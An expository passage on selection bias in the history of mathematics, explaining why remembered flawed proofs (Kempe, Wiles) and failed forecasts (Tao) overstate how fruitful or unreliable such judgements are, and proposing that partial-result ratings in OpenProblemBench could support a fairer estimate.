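Historians remember Kempe's and Wiles's flawed arguments because they led somewhere, so these cases don't show that flawed proofs are usually fruitful. Suppose mathematicians produce 1,000 flawed arguments, and 10 of them contain an idea that later works. If historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 990, half the flawed arguments they write about will be fruitful, although only 1 percent of all the flawed arguments are.

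Fermat's Last Theorem is a rare case in which failed attempts were counted. Paul Wolfskehl's bequest created a large prize for a proof in 1908, and 621 attempts arrived in the first year. None is known to have contributed to Wiles's proof, but most came from amateurs, so they don't show how often experts' flawed arguments contribute to later proofs.

The same selection affects misjudgements. People retell Tao's forecast because events contradicted it so quickly. They are less likely to retell a correct forecast that a problem would stay open for another thirty years. The cases here also come only from solved problems, and nobody yet knows which admired partial results on open problems will turn out to be useless.

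To estimate how often judgements of progress turn out to be right, researchers would need to collect attempts and judgements before the outcome is known, and keep the failures as well as the successes. The ratings of partial results in OpenProblemBench could be used for this if people solve enough of its 82 problems.
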